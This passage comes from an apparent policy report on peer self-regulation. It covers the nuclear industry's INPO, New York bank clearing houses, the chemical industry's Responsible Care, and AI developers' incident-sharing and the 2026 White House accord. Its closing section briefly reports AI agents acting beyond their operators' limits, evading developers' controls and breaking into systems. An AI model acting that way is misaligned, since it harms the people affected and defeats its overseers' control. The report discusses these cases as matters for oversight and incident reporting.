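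Short horizons have a similar effect. A reputation that earns 10 a year is worth 100 to a company that discounts future income at 10% a year, but only 50 to one that discounts it at 20%. Care would save the second company just 9 a year, so it would be careless even with a separate reputation. Volden and Wiseman (2012), in *Governmental Regulation and Self-Regulation*, similarly find that the threat of lawsuits makes a firm produce high-quality goods only if it cares enough about future business. A developer that may run out of money next year, or that expects AI to transform the economy within a few years, might give little weight to what customers will think of it in ten years. In Neeman and colleagues' model, impatience weakens the incentive to do good work under both shared and separate names, though less under a shared one.

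Some developers have little reputation to lose. With separate reputations, spending 10 on care is worthwhile only for a developer whose reputation is worth at least 56. With full sharing, the minimum is 60 if the other four developers are careful and 136 if they are careless. A new company with a reputation worth 20 would save at most 3.6 a year by taking care, although a disaster there could cost four established rivals a total of 400. A disaster can also leave the whole industry with too little reputation to lose. If all five reputations fell to 50, care would not be worthwhile for any of the developers, and another disaster would become more likely.

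## Policing by peers in nuclear power and banking

American nuclear power companies have inspected one another's plants since the early 1980s, and New York's banks monitored one another for decades before the Federal Reserve existed. Both groups cooperated because they feared a shared disaster. But peers could discipline a careless member mainly because it risked losing something it needed, such as insurance, emergency cash or permission to operate.

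### How the nuclear institute works

Rivals seldom agree to police one another until a crisis makes the danger obvious. Barnett and King give the example of Maine's lobster industry, which began to regulate itself after the fishery collapsed and important canneries closed. For nuclear power, the crisis was Three Mile Island. Every company that runs or builds a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to INPO since the industry founded it in 1979, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). The members, of which there were 27 in 2007, pay dues based on how many plants and reactors they have, and their top executives make up INPO's board.

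INPO inspects each plant about every two years with a team of 15 to 20 people. Around 2010, a third of a typical team were permanent staff, a third were on loan from power companies for 18 to 24 months, and the rest came from other companies just for that inspection. The team studied the plant's data for two weeks, spent two weeks on site and took another week or two to write and review its findings. Inspectors watch operators deal with simulated emergencies and examine maintenance, training and radiation protection. They apply standards that often go beyond the law and avoid checklists because a plant might do only what was on the list.

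INPO borrows inspectors who know how a good plant runs, and they take home ideas from the plants they visit. INPO also pays its own staff about what the industry pays, which a government regulator often can't afford to do.

After each inspection, INPO gives the plant a grade from 1 (excellent) to 5 (a substantially reduced margin of safety) and tells the company's chief executive privately. Once a year, INPO's president gathers all the chief executives in a closed room and reveals every plant's grade. Around 2010, about 40% of plants had a 1, another 40–50% had a 2, and 10–15% had a 3 or 4. The chief executive of a plant with a 4 had to explain the grade to the others on the spot. At the conference dinner, in front of everyone, INPO congratulated only the plants with a 1.

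Attendance at the meeting on grades is compulsory, according to Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010). Michael Morris, then chairman of American Electric Power, said he always knew what was going on at his company's two reactors but was less sure about two of its coal-fired units. The person who controls the budget therefore has to know about a plant's problems and face people who understand them.

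The grades also affect what a company pays for insurance. Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), which the power companies own together, covers damage to their plants and the cost of cleaning up after an accident. Its staff can read the grades at INPO's office, and it charges less for plants with better grades. AM Best, a credit rating agency, notes that NEIL can also retrospectively charge its members extra premiums, so an accident at one company could cost the others money directly. NEIL requires a reactor owner either to belong to INPO or to show that it has equally good oversight. By 2010 no company had tried to leave INPO, and leaving would have risked the company's insurance cover.

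If a company ignores its inspectors, INPO's chief executive can take the matter to the company's chief executive and then to its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the company's membership, though as of 2007 it had never done so. INPO must also make sure the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) learns of any defect the law requires the company to report. In its first 15 years, INPO persuaded some companies to shut plants or delay opening them until they had fixed particular safety problems, according to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*.

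### Peach Bottom

INPO's best-known intervention was at Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania run by Philadelphia Electric. In January 1988 INPO's president, Zack Pate, described the plant's history in a long letter to a committee of the company's board. The company's president forwarded it to the NRC later that month. Austin (1988) contains his covering letter and Pate's letter.

In December 1984, INPO's inspectors found that the plant's performance was declining and told the company's two top executives. A year later, INPO gave the plant a 5. Pate wrote to the chief executive that standards there were "unacceptably low", but the company's managers were defensive when they met the inspectors. Pate met privately with the two top executives in April 1986, and in June the NRC imposed a $200,000 penalty for operator errors. After an inspection that October, INPO raised the grade to 4.

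On 31 March 1987, the NRC ordered the plant to shut because operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO had repeatedly warned the company about poor supervision, but its inspectors had not exposed the sleeping. Six General Electric engineers, whom the company had hired to make its operators more professional, complained to its managers without success and then reported the sleeping to the NRC. A team that visits for two weeks is less likely to see such behaviour than people who work there every night, because operators behave better in front of inspectors.

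In April the company asked INPO to set up a panel of five people from the industry to advise on its recovery. But in August the company sent the NRC a recovery plan without properly reviewing it with the panel. Pate told the board's committee that the plan might well satisfy the NRC but would not change how the company managed its reactors. In September, INPO gave the plant another 5. The company also resisted showing INPO its internal investigation. An INPO manager finally read the interviews in December. They included claims that everyone in the control room had once been asleep, and that operators had played video games and fought with rubber bands.

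In his letter to the board, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He pointed out that operators and managers at the plant had lost their posts while nobody at headquarters seemed to have been held to account. He also asked the company to show the letter to NEIL, the plant's other owners and the NRC. When Austin forwarded the letter, he accepted responsibility on behalf of senior management but said it raised no new substantive issues. He resigned on 3 February, 23 days after Pate wrote the letter, according to the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert (2019). Several other executives eventually lost their jobs.

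INPO was only partly responsible for these departures. The NRC had closed the plant, and the company couldn't reopen it without the NRC's approval. A senior NRC official had also objected that the recovery plan blamed operators for management's failures. INPO contributed mainly by bypassing the executives and going to the board, and by involving the insurer and the other owners, who had their own money at stake. Before the shutdown, INPO had spent more than two years trying to persuade the executives, with little success. After Peach Bottom, other companies had more reason to take INPO's warnings seriously.

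### What improved, and who deserves the credit

In the early 1980s, a typical American nuclear plant produced 63% of the electricity it could have produced by running at full power all year. By 2007, the median was above 91%. INPO also reports that automatic emergency shutdowns fell from about six a year at a typical plant to none at most plants. Workers' radiation doses and accident rates fell to about a seventh of their earlier levels.

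Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* presents the nuclear industry's transformation after Three Mile Island as a surprising success for self-regulation. But it's hard to say how much of the improvement would have happened without INPO. Every company joined, so researchers can't compare members with similar companies that stayed out. In the same years, the NRC was also tightening its rules on training and control rooms, and plants replaced some equipment that had often failed.

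Power companies also had financial reasons to improve. An emergency shutdown costs a plant roughly $10 million even in a very simple case, according to INPO executive Jeff Place, interviewed in Camacho's *A critical moment for the nuclear safety policeman* (2026). Camacho also cites a 1998 MIT study that modelled INPO's effects and found that its work led to fewer unexpected shutdowns and more time at full output. That finding depends on an assumption about what would have happened without INPO, which nobody observed. Even Place gives most of the credit to the power companies' own staff in the American Nuclear Society's *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth* (2026), and describes INPO as one of several bodies that helped.

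The figures on output and shutdowns measure reliability better than they measure the risk of a disaster. No American power reactor has melted down since 1979, but meltdowns are so rare that this is weaker evidence than it sounds. American reactors have run for very roughly 4,500 reactor-years since then (one reactor running for one year is one reactor-year). The chance of having no meltdown in that time is about

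e^(−4,500 × risk per reactor-year).

| True risk of a meltdown | Chance of none in 4,500 reactor-years |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,500 reactor-years | 5% |
| 1 in 5,000 reactor-years | 41% |
| 1 in 20,000 reactor-years | 80% |

Given the record, the risk is unlikely to be as high as in the first row, which would mean a meltdown about every 16 years in a country with 95 reactors. But if INPO and the NRC together had reduced the risk from the second row to the third, making reactors four times safer, nobody could tell from the absence of meltdowns.

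### Secrecy, capture and lapses

People who live near a reactor can't find out its INPO grade. INPO shares the lessons of its inspections with other plants but removes the inspected plant's name, and its members agree to keep its reports confidential. In August 1988, Joseph Rhodes of the Pennsylvania Public Utility Commission (1988) complained to the NRC's chairman that this was no time for "regulatory oversight in secret". He was objecting mainly to the NRC's private dealings with Philadelphia Electric, and he pointed out that INPO itself had asked for its letter about Peach Bottom to be made public.

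INPO argues that secrecy makes people more honest. Managers may admit more to inspectors if a competitor can't use the admission to win business and a lawyer can't use it in court. Companies can also share their grades with the NRC, and INPO encourages them to let the NRC read their inspection reports. Secrecy also helps preserve the plants' shared reputation, which gives the owners of good plants a reason to help the others improve. If INPO published the grades, the public could tell good plants from bad ones, and those owners might worry less about the bad ones.

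A more serious worry is that INPO is too close to the companies it inspects. They fund it, and their executives sit on its board. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an American campaign group, has questioned whether INPO can be impartial given these ties, and has criticised INPO and the NRC for not inspecting some plants rigorously enough. Rhodes had a similar worry about the NRC, because its chairman and three of the people then running or overseeing Philadelphia Electric's reactors were all former admirals in the nuclear navy.

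Devanney, a commentator on nuclear power, agrees that the big companies control INPO, but thinks this makes it hostile to new competitors rather than lenient. He also complains that it pursues safety without regard to cost. If he is right, INPO could be strict about safety and still serve its largest members' interests.

INPO has some safeguards against leniency. It doesn't campaign for nuclear power, and no more than two of the five people on the board that accredits plants' training programmes can come from power companies. Its treatment of Philadelphia Electric shows that it could be harsh. Ho Nieh, who chairs the NRC, told Camacho that INPO's inspections are "way more intrusive than anything the NRC does". But Nieh has cited the industry's strong safety culture to justify reducing the NRC's own inspections, so he has a reason to praise INPO.

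INPO has also missed serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid leaking from the reactor's cooling system had eaten through about 15 centimetres of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel. Only a thin steel lining was holding back the cooling water. The leak had gone on for years despite inspections by INPO and the NRC.

INPO responded by asking every plant to study the case and look for unexplained signs of trouble at its own site. In 2003 it began special inspections for leaks and corrosion in reactors of the same general type, and in 2005 it added principles on safety culture to its standards. INPO reports that every American plant carried out its recommendations. One company's failure led to changes at all the others, as INPO's founders had hoped, but only after that company had come close to a serious accident.

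### The New York Clearing House

Bankers faced a shared danger long before nuclear power existed. Depositors couldn't easily judge whether a bank was sound, so when one failed, they often rushed to withdraw their money from other banks. Even a sound bank could then fail, because it had lent out much of its deposits and might have to sell assets quickly at low prices to raise cash.

Yue and Ingram, in *Industry Self-Regulation as a Solution to the Reputation Commons Problem*, describe how the New York Clearing House Association protected its members from such panics. The city's banks founded it in 1853 because each received cheques drawn on many others every day, and they wanted to settle all these debts in one place. It began to supervise its members only later, once they were used to working together.

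At first the banks pooled their reserves in a crisis. This rewarded free riders, since a cautious bank gained nothing by contributing and a reckless one could take bigger risks at the others' expense. From the 1870s, the clearing house instead issued *loan certificates*, which members could borrow in a panic and use in place of cash to pay one another.

Suppose a bank has $1 million in cash, its depositors want all of it, and it also owes other banks $500,000 for the day's cheques. It can borrow $500,000 in certificates, pay the other banks with them and keep its cash for its depositors. Borrowers paid the lending banks interest of between 6% and 10% a year. At 6%, borrowing for three months would cost this bank $7,500. Banks with plenty of reserves therefore earned interest by helping, and the others had a reason to borrow only when they had to.

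Emergency loans can encourage banks to take more risks, so the clearing house watched its members closely. Members had to keep high reserves and report their condition every week. If rumours spread about a bank, the clearing house could examine its books at any moment. A committee screened applicants, and a majority of members had to approve them. The clearing house could suspend or expel a bank that refused to share the burden in a crisis.

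This seems to have worked. Yue and Ingram report that membership reduced a bank's risk of failure by 56%, after allowing for the possibility that safer banks were more likely to join. Failures also became less common among all of Manhattan's commercial banks after the clearing house began to regulate, perhaps because calming a panic helped non-members too. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between members and non-members, because much else about banking changed in those decades. The failure rate under the clearing house was no higher than under government regulation after 1914.

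The clearing house's weakness was that its inspections and loans covered only its members, while depositors' fears spread beyond them. From the end of the 1890s, trust companies, which had originally managed the money of the wealthy, increasingly competed with banks for deposits and loans, but the clearing house kept them out. When a panic struck in 1907, it refused to help them, and Yue and Ingram conclude that this made the crisis much worse.

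Clearing houses were also losing political support. During panics, they had issued certificates in small denominations that people used as money, and critics accused them of usurping the federal government's authority. The panic of 1907 gave reformers their chance, and in 1914 the new Federal Reserve took over protecting banks from panics. Yue and Ingram point out that the certificates had not failed. The New York clearing house had issued them eight times before 1907 without a loss.

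Some reactor operators may soon be outside INPO. In April 2026, Camacho reported that several start-ups developing new kinds of reactor were reluctant to join. Of the nine companies in a federal programme to test such reactors, only one was in INPO's programme for suppliers. An adviser to one of the others, Aalo Atomics, said it was too early to commit fully to a system designed for larger plants. Most start-ups are years from selling electricity, and insurers may eventually push them to join. But if one had a serious accident before joining, INPO's members might suffer too.

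### What gave peers power

Neither group relied on goodwill. The table compares what each could use against a careless member.

| Source of power | Nuclear power companies | New York banks |
|---|---|---|
| Few members | 26 companies in 2010 | 50 to 60 banks |
| Expert inspectors | Staff from other plants | Bankers who could value one another's assets |
| A penalty that hurts | Dearer insurance, executives' jobs | No emergency loans |
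| No easy exit | A company that left might lose its insurance | A bank that left would lose the clearing service |
| A public authority | The NRC could close a plant | Little help from government in a panic |

Small numbers helped because members could keep track of one another. All the nuclear chief executives could fit in one room, and New York's bankers worked in the same district and heard the same rumours. Expertise is harder to share across a varied industry. After BP's Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, a presidential commission recommended that oil companies create a safety institute modelled partly on INPO. But it warned that oil companies used more varied technology than nuclear companies did, and might fear that inspectors from rival firms would learn their secrets.

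A penalty works best when it comes soon and falls on people who can fix the problem. A bad grade reaches a particular chief executive while there is still time to act, unlike the loss of a shared reputation. The other executives have reason to care about that grade because they fear a disaster that would hurt them all. Insurance gives a company reason to take the grade seriously even if it doesn't care what its peers think.

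The two groups differed most in their relationship with government. The clearing house disciplined its members without much help from the state, so a public authority isn't always necessary. But it had no power over the trust companies, and it lost its role when people no longer accepted private bankers as regulators. At Peach Bottom, the NRC could stop the company from operating until its management changed, which INPO could not do alone. World Nuclear News reported that William Reilly, co-chair of the commission on the oil spill, called INPO a complement to government regulation and "not a substitute for" it.

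Unlike companies in many industries, nuclear companies also had the advantage of rarely competing for customers. For most of INPO's early history, a power company usually had a local monopoly, so it lost little by teaching its neighbours how to prevent accidents. Some American power companies later began to compete, but INPO reports that they kept sharing safety information while keeping data on costs and sales private. New York's banks cooperated even though they competed throughout, but a panic could ruin any of them within days. They also refused to give the same help to the trust companies that were taking their business.

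## The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

American chemical companies responded to the Bhopal disaster with a shared code of conduct called Responsible Care. Once they had adopted it, an accident at one company no longer noticeably lowered its rivals' share prices. But in the programme's first decade, members cut their toxic pollution no faster than other chemical companies, and one study found that joining made members' plants pollute more. The programme may have prevented some serious accidents, though the evidence is weak. An industry can therefore repair its reputation without reducing all the harm that damaged it.

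### From Bhopal to a code of conduct

When methyl isocyanate, a poisonous gas, leaked from Union Carbide's plant at Bhopal in December 1984, executives at other chemical companies soon realised that their companies would suffer too. Union Carbide's chairman, Warren Anderson, called the leak an issue for the whole industry. He had an obvious reason to spread the blame, but his competitors agreed. Dave Buzelli, then a vice president of Dow Chemical, recalled learning from Bhopal that the best safety record in the world would not protect a company from another's accident. Barnett and King quote both men, along with a Monsanto manager who said that minor spills had become front-page news.

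*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) cites polls in which the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Bhopal probably caused only part of this fall, since other accidents in that decade were also well publicised. Most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another, but those who lived within a few miles of a plant did. This fits the idea that people blame a whole industry when they know little about its members.

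The companies already had an organisation that could act for them. Makers of sulphuric acid had founded what became the Chemical Manufacturers Association (now the American Chemistry Council) in 1872 to protect themselves from harmful regulation. Canadian chemical producers introduced Responsible Care in the mid-1980s, and the American association's members ratified their own version in October 1989. By 2000, chemical industries in 45 countries had some version of it, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop. Nash compared the environmental codes of American trade associations and found them only in industries that citizens and government distrusted or considered inherently unsafe.

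Every member of the association had to adopt Responsible Care. It consisted of ten principles and six codes, which together listed more than 100 management practices. The codes covered pollution, the safety of chemical processes, workers' health, transport, the safe use of products, and relations with people living near plants. They prescribed practices but set no targets for results. The pollution code, for instance, called for "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" without specifying how much. King and Lenox point out that a company could have complied by using less paper in its offices.

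Chemical companies assessed their own progress once a year and sent the association a report signed by the chief executive. No one from outside checked these assessments, whereas the nuclear industry sent inspectors into its members' plants. By 2000 the association had not expelled a single company for breaking the code, and one of its board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Antitrust law limited the penalties the association could impose, and the association also wanted to keep its members.

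Members of the programme had promised to be open about their safety and environmental policies. In 1992 a campaign organisation, the Public Interest Research Group, tested this by calling 192 of their plants with nine questions. Only 58% responded, and only 17% of those answered all nine questions, or about 19 plants, a tenth of the total. In 1996 the association began sending people from other chemical companies to review each member's procedures. When the group repeated its test in 1998, only a quarter of the plants were willing and able to provide the information, according to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014).

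### Who joined, and whether they polluted less

A programme without inspections may appeal most to the companies most likely to have an accident or face a lawsuit. Lenox (2003), in *The Prospects for Industry Self-Regulation of Environmental Externalities*, compares membership to insurance, because after an accident a company can cite its membership as evidence that it followed accepted practice and was not negligent. If nobody checks its conduct, a company can get this protection without paying for improvements. Economists call a scheme's tendency to attract the worst risks *adverse selection*. Members may also become less careful because they feel protected, which economists call *moral hazard*.

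King and Lenox tested both ideas using the toxic emissions reports that the American government has required since 1987. Their sample covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of these firms belonged to the programme in 1990, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

King and Lenox weighted emissions of 246 chemicals by toxicity. Each chemical's weight was one divided by the smallest spill, in pounds, that a company had to report to the authorities. That threshold was one pound for arsenic and 5,000 pounds for isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of the alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size in a given branch of the industry would normally emit, and measured how far each plant's emissions were above or below that amount.

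Members of Responsible Care tended to work in the more polluting branches of the industry, and to pollute more than similar firms in the same branch. The second tendency was statistically significant but slight, with a correlation of only 0.08 between membership and relative emissions. King and Lenox acknowledge that members may simply have reported their emissions more fully. Larger firms and firms with well-known names were also more likely to join. They had more to lose from the industry's bad reputation, so not every member joined to hide a poor record.

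Members improved no faster than non-members after the programme began. In the simpler of two analyses, they improved significantly more slowly. In the other, which controlled for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer significant. But its estimate of the programme's effect depended on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed an effect in either direction.

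The industry's weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, and a company could truthfully advertise this as the industry's achievement under Responsible Care. But non-members' emissions fell about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990 than before, while members' fell only about 2 points faster. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have turned critics' attention to the companies outside it. Congress also tightened the Clean Air Act in 1990, which could explain some of the change.

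### What happened to rivals' share prices

Even without making its members cleaner, Responsible Care could have protected their reputation. Barnett and King tested this by studying share prices after chemical accidents. They began with 359 possible accidents between 1980 and 2000, many of them irrelevant, such as ammonia spilled on a restaurant floor. They could establish the date, place, severity and responsible firm for 123. They excluded some of these, including Bhopal because it was so extreme, which left 92. They measured how each accident affected the share prices of other companies in a sample of 735 with chemical operations.

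The companies responsible for the accidents lost an average of 1.01% of their value over five days. The table shows the average loss at other companies in the same branch of the industry. The number of accidents in each period is estimated from the share of the study's observations from that period.

| Period | Average loss at other companies | Accidents, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Before Bhopal, 1980–84 | 0.3% | 4 |
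| Between Bhopal and the programme, 1985–89 | 1.1% | 16 |
| After the programme began, 1990–2000 | negligible | 73 |

A loss of 1.1% is $110 million for a company worth $10 billion. It is also about as large as the average loss over the whole two decades at the companies that had the accidents. Chemical companies in the late 1980s therefore seem to have shared a reputation almost fully, at least in the short run.

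The rise after Bhopal is less certain than the later fall, because the study includes only about four accidents from before Bhopal. Share prices move together after an accident, so each accident provides little more than one piece of evidence. The executives' accounts support the result, though, and several executives described the change before anyone had measured it.

The later decline in spillovers could have causes other than the programme, but investors' fading memories of Bhopal are a doubtful one, because the decline depended on whether the company that had the accident belonged to the trade association. Before the programme, an accident at a member cost other companies about 0.8 percentage points more than an accident at a non-member. Afterwards this extra loss disappeared. Fading memories should have reduced the harm from both kinds of accident, but Barnett and King found no significant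 general decline once they allowed for the difference between the two. They also found no significant tendency for spillovers to shrink with the time since the disaster.

Milder accidents don't explain the change either, because the study took account of deaths and injuries, and fewer accidents don't explain it because the study measured the loss from each one. Barnett and King also allowed for the time since the previous accident, company size, and the kinds of company that tended to join. They could not rule out that members had improved in ways the data didn't show, in which case investors would have been right to see an accident at a member company as bad luck.

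An accident at a member company did less harm to other companies than an accident at a non-member, but members were no better protected from either kind of accident than companies that had never joined. This should have encouraged free riding, yet the programme lasted. One possible reason is that chemical companies sell much of their output to one another, so a large buyer can press its suppliers to join, though Barnett and King found only a few anecdotes of this.

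### Reassurance instead of safety

Barnett and King think the programme worked mainly through communication. Members gave thousands of plant tours. The association spent millions of dollars on advertising and improved an emergency centre that connected firefighters and other rescuers with experts on the chemicals they faced. One city manager who toured an Exxon plant said he had lost his earlier fears. He had learned how much testing and monitoring the plant did, but it could have been doing all of it for years.

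Reassurance of this kind can be honest. If people overestimated the danger of chemical plants after Bhopal, a tour may have given them a more accurate view. But the same tour would also calm people who were right to worry, and companies have a financial reason to offer it either way.

In a hypothetical example, accidents at chemical companies take $4 billion a year off the value of their rivals. New safety equipment would halve the number of accidents and cost the industry $1.5 billion a year. Plant tours and advertising would halve the loss from each accident by reassuring the public, and would cost $100 million. Either would save $2 billion, so the companies start with the tours and advertising, which cost less. Accidents then cost rivals only $2 billion a year, and halving their number would save just $1 billion, which is less than the equipment costs. The companies therefore don't buy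 the equipment, although they would have if they had not been able to reassure the public for less.

A real company would have other reasons to buy the equipment, such as avoiding its own losses and protecting its workers. But a shared reputation by itself rewards whatever reassures outsiders, who may find it hard to tell whether a company is safe or only looks safe. Lawmakers who accept a voluntary commitment from AI developers could have the same difficulty.

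Barnett and King suggest that many scholars may have misjudged the purpose of industry programmes when they concluded that the programmes had failed. Several studies had found that such programmes don't improve their members' conduct. But if Responsible Care was meant to prevent boycotts and new regulations, it could succeed while its members went on polluting as before.

### More pollution but perhaps fewer accidents

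Later research tried harder to separate the programme's effects from the effects of which companies chose to join. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 chemical plants from 1988 to 2001 and looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant being studied. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, gives the example of Dow. If local pressure forces Dow to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Dow can meet the programme's standards more cheaply and is more likely to join. Its Louisiana plant then belongs to the programme too, although Dow faced no such pressure there.

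By this method, membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so joining cancelled almost four years of that decline. The earlier version, which used a smaller sample and measured pollution per employee, found increases of 7–9% in air pollution, and only in some of its analyses. The method also assumes that a clean-up at one plant doesn't affect the others. If Dow moved its dirtiest work from New Jersey to Louisiana, the extra pollution in Louisiana would be wrongly counted as an effect of Responsible Care. It is therefore safer to conclude that the programme didn't reduce pollution than that it increased it by 15.9%.

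The same two economists reached a much more favourable conclusion about accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied 2,963 plants over the same years and estimated that the programme prevented 69% of serious accidents at members' plants, defined as those that killed at least one person or put at least three in hospital. The slides for their *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?* show that members' plants nevertheless had more of these accidents than other plants did.

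| Plants | Serious accidents per 100 plants a year |
|---|---|
| Non-members' plants, actual rate | 1.12 |
| Members' plants, actual rate | 1.59 |
| Members' plants, modelled with the programme | 1.32 |
| Members' plants, modelled without the programme | 4.31 |

The estimated benefit is the difference between the last two rows. It depends on the claim that members' plants were hazardous enough to have had nearly four times as many accidents as other plants without Responsible Care. Members did tend to work in more dangerous branches of the industry, but that is a very large gap. The result was significant only at the 10% level, a weaker standard than researchers usually require. A second method, which matched members' plants with non-members' plants that looked similar, produced an estimate of only 0.66 accidents prevented per 100 plants a year. Even that reduction would have saved about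 $180 million a year.

If both findings are right, the programme reduced accidents but not pollution. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran's explanation is that companies gained more from preventing accidents. Fewer accidents mean lower insurance and liability costs, and a company can prevent some simply by getting its managers to pay attention. Responsible Care encouraged that attention, because chief executives had to sign the annual reports and faced their peers at regional meetings every quarter. Workers also wanted to avoid getting hurt. Cutting pollution often required expensive new equipment, and the law didn't yet restrict some of the chemicals, so a company saved little by releasing less of them. Much of the harm from pollution also falls on third parties, and a company's concern for its reputation does little to protect them.

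This qualifies the idea that Responsible Care offered only reassurance. The programme may have made companies safer where safety was inexpensive and already in their interest, while only improving their image where it was neither.

### Outside auditors

Li and colleagues write that by 2002, government rules had caught up with Responsible Care's requirements, outsiders had lost faith in the programme, and some members were distancing themselves from it. That June, the industry association decided to require *third-party certification*, in which independent auditors check that a company follows the rules. Members had to seek certification from 2005, complete it by the end of 2007 and renew it every three years.

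Li and colleagues tested whether the auditors made plants safer by comparing the change in accidents at members' plants with the change at non-members' plants, using 1,460 plants between 1995 and 2010. Certification had no significant effect on accidents of any kind. They also found no significant benefit from the programme as a whole in those years, so it may have prevented accidents only at first, before other companies caught up. But serious accidents are rare (the earlier study found 304 in nearly 24,000 plant-years), and a sample of about that size could easily miss a moderate improvement.

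Pollution seems to have responded better to certification. Li and colleagues cite Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) as evidence that members cut their pollution relative to non-members once certification began. They conclude that auditors are most useful where companies have little reason to improve on their own. The explanation is plausible, but in the same years the association also replaced its old codes with a new management system and began to discipline some members, so auditing may not account for the whole reduction. The auditors also certified how a company managed its risks and did not limit its emissions.

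Criticism from researchers seems to have helped bring about these reforms. When Lenox presented further results in 2002, an industry representative replied that the association had already modernised its codes and introduced a security programme with outside verification, according to Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King, who is hardly a neutral judge of his research's influence, writes that the industry resisted at first, then changed the programme's leadership and designed a system for disciplining members. He adds that a federal report credited the research he did with Lenox.

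King and Lenox could make their case only because the law required every large chemical plant, member or not, to report its toxic emissions to the government. Without those reports, outsiders would have had to judge Responsible Care by the companies' own assessments and the plant tours. King and Lenox noted that a study like theirs would be almost impossible in many industries.

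## Whether AI developers can police one another

By early December 2026, AI developers had agreed to share some information about failures and to let a few outsiders examine their work. But they had little power to make one another more careful. Few controlled anything their rivals needed, such as the insurance and emergency loans used to discipline nuclear companies and New York's banks, respectively. Those that did, such as Google, which supplies Anthropic with computing power, are not publicly known to have withheld it over safety. When developers did hold back, they were mostly responding to their own failures. Stronger arrangements would probably need legal backing.

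### What each arrangement can compel

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry body, in 2023. It can't inspect its members' laboratories or fine them, but it has been useful against competitors outside it. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google unite to combat AI model copying in China* reports that these three companies use the forum to share information about *distillation*, which is training a new model on an existing one's answers. American officials reportedly think that unauthorised distillation costs American developers billions of dollars in profit a year. Cooperation is easy here because a company can report an attempt to copy its model without embarrassment, but it may face a lawsuit if it reports a break-in by its own AI agents.

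In August, an Nvidia-led alliance of more than 120 technology organisations also proposed a way for developers to exchange reports of their failures, called the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Members would report incidents and near misses in confidence, warn anyone affected and study the causes together, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. The organisers want SAFE to focus on learning rather than blame or enforcement. It could help careful developers correct faults they have in common with others, but careless developers could ignore its advice.

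The federal government began to build its own reporting system in October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes how the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and put a defence official in charge of designing the process. Three federal agencies also published voluntary guidance on "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that breach its operator's limits. The guidance covers near misses and incidents that affect nobody outside the company.

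Existing state law leaves out most such events. California requires large developers to report critical safety incidents, but state officials said the attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. *The Courtesy Regime*, a commentary on the summer's disclosures, explains that the law defines a catastrophic risk as one that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The law also covers models that evade their developer's controls, but OpenAI had switched off the relevant safeguards for its test. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, or about ten minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $50 billion a year.

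The White House accord covers more of what developers do. On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page document with President Trump, promising four layers of control:

1. Internal controls to monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking.
2. An internal team to check that the controls work.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator.
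4. An independent committee of the board to oversee all of this.

Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it created no new legal requirements (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It also leaves the companies to decide what an audit involves, and names no common auditor or testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*). Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, adds that it doesn't define independence, so a company could hire the firm that helped design its controls to judge whether they work. She is right about this gap, though her own firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules.

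On 3 December, the companies agreed on deadlines with the government. They are to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They also "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). It is therefore too early to say whether most signatories will do what they promised.

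| Arrangement | Consequence for a developer that refuses | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | None set by law | Members share information on model copying |
| SAFE | None | Proposed in August |
| Federal incident reporting | No specific penalty | Voluntary guidance published in October |
| California's incident law | Fine of up to $1 million per violation | In force, but with a very high threshold |
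| Outside evaluators | Bad publicity | At work in Anthropic, agreements signed at OpenAI |
| White House accord | Bad publicity | Deadlines set for December and January |

Voluntary promises may still have some legal force, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers. A developer that advertised controls it didn't have would risk such action, but a developer can avoid that risk by promising little.

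### Evaluators inside the companies

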